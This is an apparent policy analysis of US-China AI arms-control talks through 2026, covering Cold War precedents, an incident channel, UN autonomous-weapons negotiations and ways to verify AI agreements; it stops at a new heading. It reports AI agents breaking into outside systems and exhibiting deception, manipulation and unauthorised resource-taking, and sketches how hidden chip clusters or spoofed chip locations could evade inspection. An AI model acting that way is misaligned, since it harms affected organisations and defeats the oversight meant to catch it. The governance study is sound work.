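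### What fear produced

Fear led to communication and accident measures more readily than to limits on weapons, and the incentives to cheat help to explain why:

| Agreement | What honesty cost | What secret cheating could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (not adopted) | American bombs, and Soviet secrecy and the Soviet bomb programme | A monopoly of atomic weapons |
| Hotline and accidents agreement | Some embarrassment and a little information | Almost nothing |
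| Biological Weapons Convention | For Washington, weapons of doubtful use | A secret arsenal |
| 1987 missile treaty | A class of missiles | Some hidden missiles, if inspectors missed them |

These few cases cannot show how much of the difference is due to fear. Rivals might have installed a hotline just because it was cheap and useful to both. Fear probably helped by putting accidents on the agenda, while the low cost made it easy to agree. Limits on weapons required more than fear. The United States gave up biological weapons that it did not much want, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had inspectors.

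Countries that first agree on communication measures instead of limits can still agree to limits later. The talks that led to the 1971 agreement produced the first limits on strategic missiles the following year. The American risk reduction centre later ran communications links in support of two treaties that cut missiles, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987). A modest agreement can create offices and habits that a more ambitious one needs, although the ambitious one may not follow.

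### Where AI differs

In all these cases, governments owned the weapons and could make promises about them directly. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, points out that competing companies develop American AI and concludes that many more people must take part in talks. Before Washington could promise to report AI accidents, it would need the power to make companies tell it about them. Private ownership can also make concealment harder. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems within days, while the truth about Sverdlovsk took more than a decade to emerge.

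Sullivan also thinks there is a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but that a single AI model can both advance science and cause terrible harm. This contrast is broadly right, although the nuclear line was blurrier than he suggests, as Atoms for Peace showed. Oppenheimer's group even relied on treating uranium so that nobody could use it in a weapon, which is not technically possible. AI is more like biology, where the same building could make vaccines or weapons, and biology is the less encouraging precedent.

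It is also unclear how much AI would be enough. A country that can strike back after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, which makes a limit easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically valuable.

The greatest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that an AI system that escapes control could harm its developer first. In 1946 Americans feared what an enemy would do with the bomb, which could not disobey its owner. The risk to the developer makes a government careful only if it believes that its own laboratories could fail. Even after a failure, a government may carry on, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program after anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

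The 1971 agreement is poorly suited to this danger. It required the owner of a stray weapon to make it harmless, which assumes that the owner still can. It also let each government decide whether its own safeguards were good enough. If Washington and Beijing copied that rule for AI, each would remain the sole judge of how carefully its laboratories supervised systems that were designing their successors.

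## The record of military AI talks from 2023 to 2026

The 1971 accidents agreement specified what Washington and Moscow had to report to each other. By early December 2026, the United States and China had published nothing so specific about AI. They had agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for incidents, and had twice agreed to keep people involved in some military decisions. The exact wording matters because each government wrote its own account of what the two had agreed.

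### Talks under Biden

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI. The delegations met only once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

The delegations seem to have come to discuss different things. The United States sent officials who worked on technology policy, while a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. Americans reportedly complained that they had too few technical experts to talk to. Diplomats are well suited to arguing about export controls, but a discussion of how an AI agent might escape a test needs people who have run such tests.

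Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's written account also included the nuclear point, so that point is probably the firmest agreement the two countries have reached on military AI.

The statement also required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. It covers only the decision to use them. AI could still analyze satellite data, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve or reject it. The idea was familiar to both sides, because scholars and former officials had discussed limits on military AI for years in unofficial meetings such as those between Brookings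 and Tsinghua University.

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI for more than two years.

### Trade officials take over

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The summit produced few major new deals and left the strategic competition unchanged, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). But the leaders discussed AI, and four days after the summit ended, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

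In July, Reuters reported that the first round would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. It would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. His counterpart was Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

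A treasury secretary is an odd choice for AI talks if the main worry is that AI might escape control. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai explain that the 2024 talks treated AI as a matter for diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas trade negotiators now handle most of the coordination. They think the reason is practical, since the trade teams already meet often and have a stable relationship. They expect the dialogue to lean towards trade questions, especially export controls.

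Both effects seem likely. Trade negotiators have their leaders' attention and are used to trading concessions. But if the same people handle tariffs and AI accidents, a tariff dispute could interrupt accident reporting. Beijing set a precedent in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. After the summit, each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical, and both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November,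 while the Chinese State Council expected it in November.

The oddest difference is that the White House announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. Only the Chinese wording makes clear that the channel covers more than superintelligence.

Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The details were still unsettled as of 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The summer's accidents show how much remained undecided. An American agent that copied unpublished statistics from a Chinese ministry might count as an incident, a nuisance or a crime. If the agent belonged to a company, Washington might not consider it a government matter.

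A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The quoted parts of the September texts contain no promise to answer.

### Several versions of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent described their understanding on CNBC the next day. In the remarks that Frudd quotes, he put the rule in three ways:

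- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These rules would differ greatly in practice. Suppose an admiral orders an attack on an enemy fleet, and 500 drones then choose their own targets for six hours. The third version allows this because a human launched the operation. The second probably forbids it, unless each strike is too small to be "major". The first forbids it, and would also forbid the guns many warships already carry that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person.

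The drones that open fire in a strait might fall outside both of the narrower versions, because nobody would have launched a major operation. The shooting would become one only if the other side's navy fired back. So the understanding may not cover the accident that seems most likely to start a war.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted sentence does not say that Trump agreed, and it does not mention the military. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding Bessent described.

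Trump gave a third account. He spoke of "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Yet he said in his speech at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented this as a disagreement between the two leaders. The remarks are compatible if Trump objects to rules from international bodies but not to rules that he makes with Xi. He has not said what rules he would make with Xi.

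The value of such an unwritten understanding is uncertain. If a Chinese or American commander handed a major attack over to AI, the other government could point to Bessent's words, which also cover more than the Lima statement's single subject of nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' written accounts, while the Shenzhen rule rests on the recollection of Bessent, a treasury secretary who commands no forces. No Chinese official is known to have repeated his version.

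American law does not yet require what he described either. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress has not passed them. On 30 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Long-standing Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every attack. The new command could therefore follow existing policy and still break the broadest version of the Shenzhen rule.

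Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, in the first summit of all three leaders. AP called the results modest in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, and their countries are to hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three. But Bessent attributed the AI understanding only to Trump and Xi, so Russia does not seem to be part of it, which is an awkward gap because Russia inherited the clearest precedent for automating a nuclear launch.

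Trump is due to host the next large gathering of leaders, the G20 summit in Miami, in mid-December. Both sides could easily put the Shenzhen rule in writing there if they want to.

### What each side wanted

China has reportedly asked the United States to distinguish security threats from technological competition, and to accept rules that bind American companies. Neither demand sounds unreasonable, but both are difficult for Washington to accept. If Chinese progress in AI counts only as competition, the United States has a weaker case for denying China advanced chips. Holding American companies to the same rules as Chinese ones would require Trump to impose the kind of regulation he has promised to prevent.

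The American side had its own commercial aims. According to Asia Times (2026), intellectual property protection was expected to be near the top of the September agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. American officials had by then accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. Chinese commentators took the invitation as a sign that Washington feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected American controls to tighten whatever the talks achieved.

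On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. Bessent's Treasury therefore talks to China about AI risk and also helped write the latest chip restrictions. A Chinese negotiator could hardly treat these as separate subjects, even if he does.

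Bessent insists that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and says China is probably many years behind in chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner with a clear lead and enough fear of catastrophe can pause first. Bessent instead concludes that the United States must keep its lead. That makes sense if he fears losing the race much more than losing control of AI.

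He also told CNBC that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong about the accidents of 2026, in which the agents known to have broken into other organisations' systems ran on American models. It is also wrong about at least one deliberate attack, the espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. If the leader of the American delegation believes the claim, he will probably treat the incident channel mainly as a way to complain about China, and Chinese officials will easily find counterexamples.

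Chinese negotiators also have a weakness, because they can ask for shared control over AI but have not publicly offered to tell Washington when a Chinese laboratory has an accident. Since the two governments disagree about chips, American regulation and the speed of development, they could agree most easily on subjects that put neither of them at a disadvantage in the AI race.

### Whether the accidents moved them

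Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the accidents cannot explain why it began. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, Reuters reported the plans for September, so officials must have been working on those plans for some time.

Fear of AI may still have played a part in May, but it was probably fear of misuse rather than loss of control. People can use a model for harmful ends even if it remains perfectly obedient. South China Morning Post describes concern in both countries about the misuse of increasingly powerful systems. Anthropic had shown that spring that its Mythos Preview model could find thousands of unknown software flaws, which would give governments reason to worry about attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Xi used similar language in September. According to *‘Always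 under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's account of the summit says that the two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

The accidents are a better explanation for the incident channel. It deals with incidents, and Bessent worked on it in September, when the American laboratories' disclosures were still in the news. ChinaTechNews connects the agreement with weeks of calls for stricter regulation, and Veja mentions the agents that broke into government websites. These connections come from journalists, and no official on either side is known to have named the accidents as the reason. Researchers had also already proposed such channels, so leaders who needed a result for their summit could use an existing proposal.

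The timing is fairly consistent with leaders' diplomacy as the main cause. Every bilateral step since 2023 except the Geneva talks came out of a meeting between presidents, and Shenzhen was Trump and Xi's third substantial meeting of 2026. If fear had been the main cause, one might expect some contact soon after the July attack, when each government had most reason to wonder what the other's laboratories were doing, but none is publicly known.

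Both leaders also had economic reasons to get along. Kang notes that their trade truce was expiring, and Trump wanted Xi to buy more American farm products. A statement about human control gave them something agreeable to announce without either side making a concession. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) did not expect the leaders' declarations in Shenzhen to change the large disputes, including those over AI.

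Trade and diplomacy explain why the leaders wanted something to agree on, but not why they chose AI. The most plausible account is that diplomacy determined the timing of the talks, worry about misuse helped put AI on the agenda, and the accidents made incidents an obvious topic. The next few months may provide a better test. If the dialogue survives a serious trade dispute, or if one government uses the channel after an accident when no summit is planned, fear is probably a stronger motive than it now appears.

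Fear also seems to have hindered agreement when it was used to argue for regulation. In September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders did much the same in November. Trump has little reason to object to a request to report accidents, but he sees a request to govern the technology as an attempt to slow American companies, even when the same danger motivates both requests.

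### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva were finishing an older negotiation on the same subject. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Their seventh review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, the night after Bessent's interview.

The members agreed that a group of government experts will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Their previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, so this is a small step forward. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

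Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Their opposition was enough to block it because the convention makes decisions by consensus.

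American diplomats were resisting a treaty on human control of weapons in the same week that Bessent announced an understanding on the subject. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a government can sincerely want a person involved in major attacks and still think that a treaty would bind only careful armies. But if Washington will not accept the rule from 100 countries in a form that its courts could enforce, Beijing has reason to question Washington's commitment to it.

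In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, China described the weapons it considers unacceptable. They are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and "evolve", meaning they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected. This is the closest any great power has come to bringing self-improvement into the weapons talks.

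As a limit, the Chinese definition would hardly restrain anybody. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, an army could field a drone that hunts people without supervision, as long as someone can turn it off. Since no sensible general wants a weapon that nobody can stop, governments can write a shared fear of uncontrollable machines into a rule like this without giving up anything they planned to build.

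The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a broader ban, on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Unpredictability is a more useful test than China's because it depends on what the user can foresee. A drone with ordinary, unchanging software could fail that test in a crowded strait. The committee regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

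### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes reveal differences between states that consensus decisions hide. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it, China abstained, and Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against it (Human Rights Watch 2024). A year later, 166 countries voted for a second resolution and three voted against it (Human Rights Watch 2024). Russia was again among the opponents.

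Support has since stayed at about that level. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the dangers named in the resolution, including an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. These majorities have not persuaded the governments with the most advanced weapons.

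The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. That would produce clear rules sooner, but they would apply mostly to countries that are not racing to build the weapons. The rules might still make the weapons less acceptable.

The American position has changed the most. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on military uses of AI in general. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation objected that the text could lead to a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In practical terms, the resolution only asked for a report and a three-day meeting in 2026.

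The United States even opposed a text about nuclear weapons that resembles what Biden had agreed with Xi. United Nations records show that Mexico drafted a resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports that the resolution called for human oversight of the systems that govern nuclear weapons, and that the UN committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and other nuclear-armed states voting against.

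The resolution covers whole systems, including those that gather warnings, while the Lima statement covered only the decision to fire, so the vote does not prove that the Trump administration wants to automate a nuclear launch. But it fits a pattern in which Washington rejects a principle in a UN text and accepts something close to it from Xi in private. A Russian or Chinese official could conclude that the United States objects more to the UN as a forum than to the rule itself. If so, a bilateral text has better prospects than a treaty, but it will leave out nearly every other country that is buying armed drones.

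### Voluntary declarations

Governments have been more willing to sign non-binding declarations, though the great powers are losing interest in those too. The Netherlands held the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its call to action, and the organisers did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, neither signed, and only about a third of the governments present did.

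China refused to endorse the Seoul document two months before Xi accepted the nuclear statement in Lima, which suggests that Beijing did not object to human control itself. It may have disliked endorsing a document that America's allies had organised, or thought the concession was worth more coming from Xi in person.

The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023. Dozens of countries joined, mostly US allies and partners, but China and Russia did not. The declaration addresses loss of control in practical terms. States should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and if a military system keeps learning or updating itself, they should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features have not degraded. This is sound engineering advice, but it concerns systems that adjust themselves in use, which are still a long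 way from systems that design their successors.

Civilian AI is discussed in a separate set of meetings. Within about six weeks in summer 2026, G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies in France and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, 2026). The UN limited that dialogue to non-military AI, so delegates can discuss how companies develop their models but not how armies use them. The weapons talks cover military use and mostly leave out how companies develop models. A laboratory that uses military money to improve its own AI would be hard to discuss in either place.

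### What the agreed words cover

Most of the agreed words are about the use of force. A few concern incidents, and almost none limit how anyone develops AI:

| Text | Accepted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | United States, China and others, but not Russia | Risks of frontier AI, including "unintended issues of control"; no limits |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
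| September 2026 texts | United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for undefined incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and, by Bessent's account, China | Human involvement in military decisions, or in major ones |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | All members of the weapons convention, including Russia | Work on an instrument for autonomous weapons |

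The Bletchley Declaration is the exception because it names the fear directly and both the United States and China accepted it. The signatories of this civilian declaration promised research and cooperation but no restraint. The September dialogue could also take up AI development, since the phrase "risks and benefits" does not exclude it. Bessent has spoken of exchanging methods for testing advanced models, which would be the first bilateral work on what happens inside laboratories.

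No official American-Chinese text is known to mention AI that improves itself, but unofficial talks have addressed it. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This restriction also applies to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers recursive self-improvement as researchers usually understand it. It would still allow a laboratory to pursue such improvement if its managers approved each step, however quickly the steps followed one another.

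The governments have not adopted that line or any weaker version of it. If a laboratory in San Francisco or Shanghai had an AI that designed a better successor every week, nothing the two governments had agreed by December 2026 would clearly oblige anyone to tell the other government. An official could report it through the incident channel, but would first have to decide that a research success counted as an incident.

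## Studies of whether an agreement could be checked

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated how well states could check several kinds of AI agreement. More than 20 researchers, led from the University of Oxford, contributed. They judged that states cannot check rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verifiability as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years. Most of the promises Washington and Beijing have made so far concern the use of force, the area where they could check each other least.

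### Reporting an accident

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. Beijing will get a warning through the incident channel only if the company notices the break-in and tells Washington. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

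Experts have different triggers in mind. Triolo suggests an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both leaders should quickly hear of any incident that affects nuclear command systems. An investor asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

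A low threshold could bury urgent notices under trivial ones, while a high one would leave out near misses. A graded scale might help, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed one. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, taking resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradually drifting out of alignment. Under drift they include AI systems that modify their own design or training, which gives recursive self-improvement a place on the list. The levels run roughly as follows:

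| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours, in research or in use |
| 1 | Some of them, but only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more behaviours in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
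| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and harm on a large scale |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2 on the institute's own scale. Yet it identified three of the scale's listed behaviours in the AISI case: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. Two in one system suggest Level 3, and three in one case are among the signs of Level 4. The scale joins some of its conditions with "and/or", so it is hard to tell which are necessary. If outsiders can reasonably dispute the institute's own rating, two suspicious governments would probably dispute it during a crisis. A plain fact, such as an agent entering a foreign network without permission, would make a better trigger.

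Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in use at scale, so waiting for a high rating would be risky. Chinese experts know of the scale. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting it as private researchers at forums in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. There is no public sign that the Chinese government has adopted it.

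### Why a state might stay silent

A government might hide an incident because a notice could reveal that an unreleased model exists, what it can do and which defences it got through. If the agent belonged to a spy agency, sending a notice would also mean admitting to an operation. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The rival can check only part of the promise. If it finds an intrusion into its own networks, it can ask why nobody reported it, so a state that conceals many intrusions will probably be caught eventually. But the rival would find no trace of an accident that stays inside a foreign laboratory.

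*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a host government's failure to report a violation on its own territory could be evidence that it was complicit, because it should normally detect the violation before a foreign inspector does. In July 2026, however, OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is a serious problem for this idea. A failure to report would be better evidence if both countries required developers to monitor their agents in real time. The Institute for Security and Technology found that such monitoring was missing in all the incidents it examined.

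It also found that the organisations disclosed different amounts of detail, and it raises the question of what a standard form should contain. A short form agreed in advance would limit what a government reveals, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. It could cover when the agent got in, which systems it reached, whether it is still running and whether its owner can stop it.

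### A person in the decision to fire

Two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for a person's approval, and a satellite image can't show that setting. An inspector who reads the code can't know what the army will install the next day. Few armies would let a rival read their targeting software at all, because the rival would also learn how to fool the weapon.

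Command practice is just as hard to inspect. Whether an officer really makes the decision depends on orders, training, workload and the time available, all of which a commander can change without moving any equipment. Published doctrine and observed exercises give some clues. In combat, a drone that keeps selecting targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link is probably operating without human control, but this evidence appears only after the rule has been broken.

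The promise about nuclear weapons covers a decision that a few people would make in secret, so a rival would have even less to observe.

Counting computers would not help much either. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that much smaller AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. A state could therefore pass every inspection of its data centres and still deploy drones that find and attack people without human supervision.

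Digital records might settle some disputes afterwards. Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments for data centres. These are short codes calculated from a file so that any later change to the file can be detected. A navy could in principle give its rival a code for each day's firing log and disclose the log only if the two sides disputed an attack. The code would show whether anyone had altered the log since that day, but not whether the log was true when the navy wrote it or whether the officer who pressed the button had time to think.

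### What inspectors could count

Limits on AI development are easier to check because large projects need a lot of equipment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty that would require an international network of AI safety institutes to audit any project using more than a set amount of computing. Researchers mostly focus on the specialised chips that run AI, because algorithms and data take up hardly any space and electricity has many other uses.

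Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions: whether a developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether its known data centres did any other work, and whether it has undeclared chips. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of the four checks, so excellent inspections of known sites achieve little if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would need permission but no new technology. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing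 its replies to their signals, since the delay limits how far away it can be. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it seem to be somewhere else.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, treats location reports from chips only as supplementary evidence. It also proposes surveillance of the black market, including smugglers and chip repairers, who could gather enough chips for a hidden cluster. Officials would also interview people who work around AI, including air-conditioning installers.

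Inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. They could re-run a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The link is fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow for the constant exchange that a large training run needs.

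The judgements in this table come from Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart:

| Method | Readiness | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records and supply-chain tracking | Could begin soon, though chips already sold are harder to trace | Smuggling |
| Site inspection | Possible now | The host must let inspectors in, and they see only declared sites |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could be added to existing data centres, but the analysis is unsolved | A capable state could disguise its work, and small violations disappear in the margin of error |
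| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Months to years of development | Both sides must trust the device, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions exist; new ones would take years to spread | Skilled states could probably break current versions, and suppliers could hide functions in new ones |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Among the quickest to set up | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
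| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

These studies are more encouraging about future verification systems than about existing ones. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research before they can be used, and nobody has yet tested a complete system against a government trying to cheat. The agreement among the three studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher helped to write the Oxford study and Miles Brundage contributed to both that study and Baker and colleagues' paper. The latter is a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed.

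### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses invented but plausible figures to show how large a forbidden training run would look. Suppose the run takes 10²⁶ operations, a developer wants to finish it in 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

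At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they draw about 45 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from a rival's intelligence agencies.

If better methods triple efficiency every year, then after two years the same result takes a ninth of the computing, or about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. A factory or a military base could plausibly account for that much power. A cheater who took nine months instead of three could do it with 1,200 chips.

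If AI took over more of the research and efficiency rose tenfold each year instead, the run would shrink faster:

| | Chips | Power | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3.2% |
| After two years, efficiency tripling yearly | 3,600 | 5 MW | 0.36% |
| After two years, efficiency rising tenfold yearly | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.03% |

The last column matters for inspectors who try to account for all computing in a country with a million AI chips. At the start, they can rule out a secret run if they can explain about 97% of what the chips did. Two years later they must explain 99.6%, or 99.97% if AI has sped up the research. The run needs fewer than 1,000 chips after just over three years without that speedup, or about a year and a half with it. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make this method of detecting it less effective, and the decline would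 be fastest when governments were most afraid of it.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, which should still need very large clusters, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. This approach suits an agreement to pace AI development better than a permanent moratorium. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or expensive experiments on new algorithms, but those limits would need verification too. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that small data centres can train large models together. They therefore propose inspecting small centres as well, which makes the system more intrusive.

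### Checking a limit on automated research

A rule against automating AI research would be harder to check than a limit on training. Automated research mostly involves running existing models, as a chatbot service does, and conducting experiments that may be small. The slow links that would block a large training run would still allow much of this work. Foreign observers can't judge this work from a company's public products either, because the company need not sell the system that does its research.

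An inspector would have to know what the models were working on and who was directing them. Developers could declare this, and inspectors could check what they declared against records of the models' work. But the two sides would first have to define how much human direction is enough, and Anthropic's estimate of automation depends on how it defines "leading".

Employees would be a better source than any sensor on whether people still did the research. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to work, and the MIRI draft argues that states would sign such a strict agreement only when concern about AI was widespread, so some insiders would probably come forward. But automation reduces the number of insiders. If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others, a project with 500 such people has a 99% chance of being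 exposed within a year, and one with 50 has about a 39% chance.

Even 500 might not be enough under a government that punishes informers severely. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff. Fear and loyalty affect everyone in a programme at once, so assuming that people decide independently whether to inform makes the figures too optimistic.

### The claim that AI cannot be inspected

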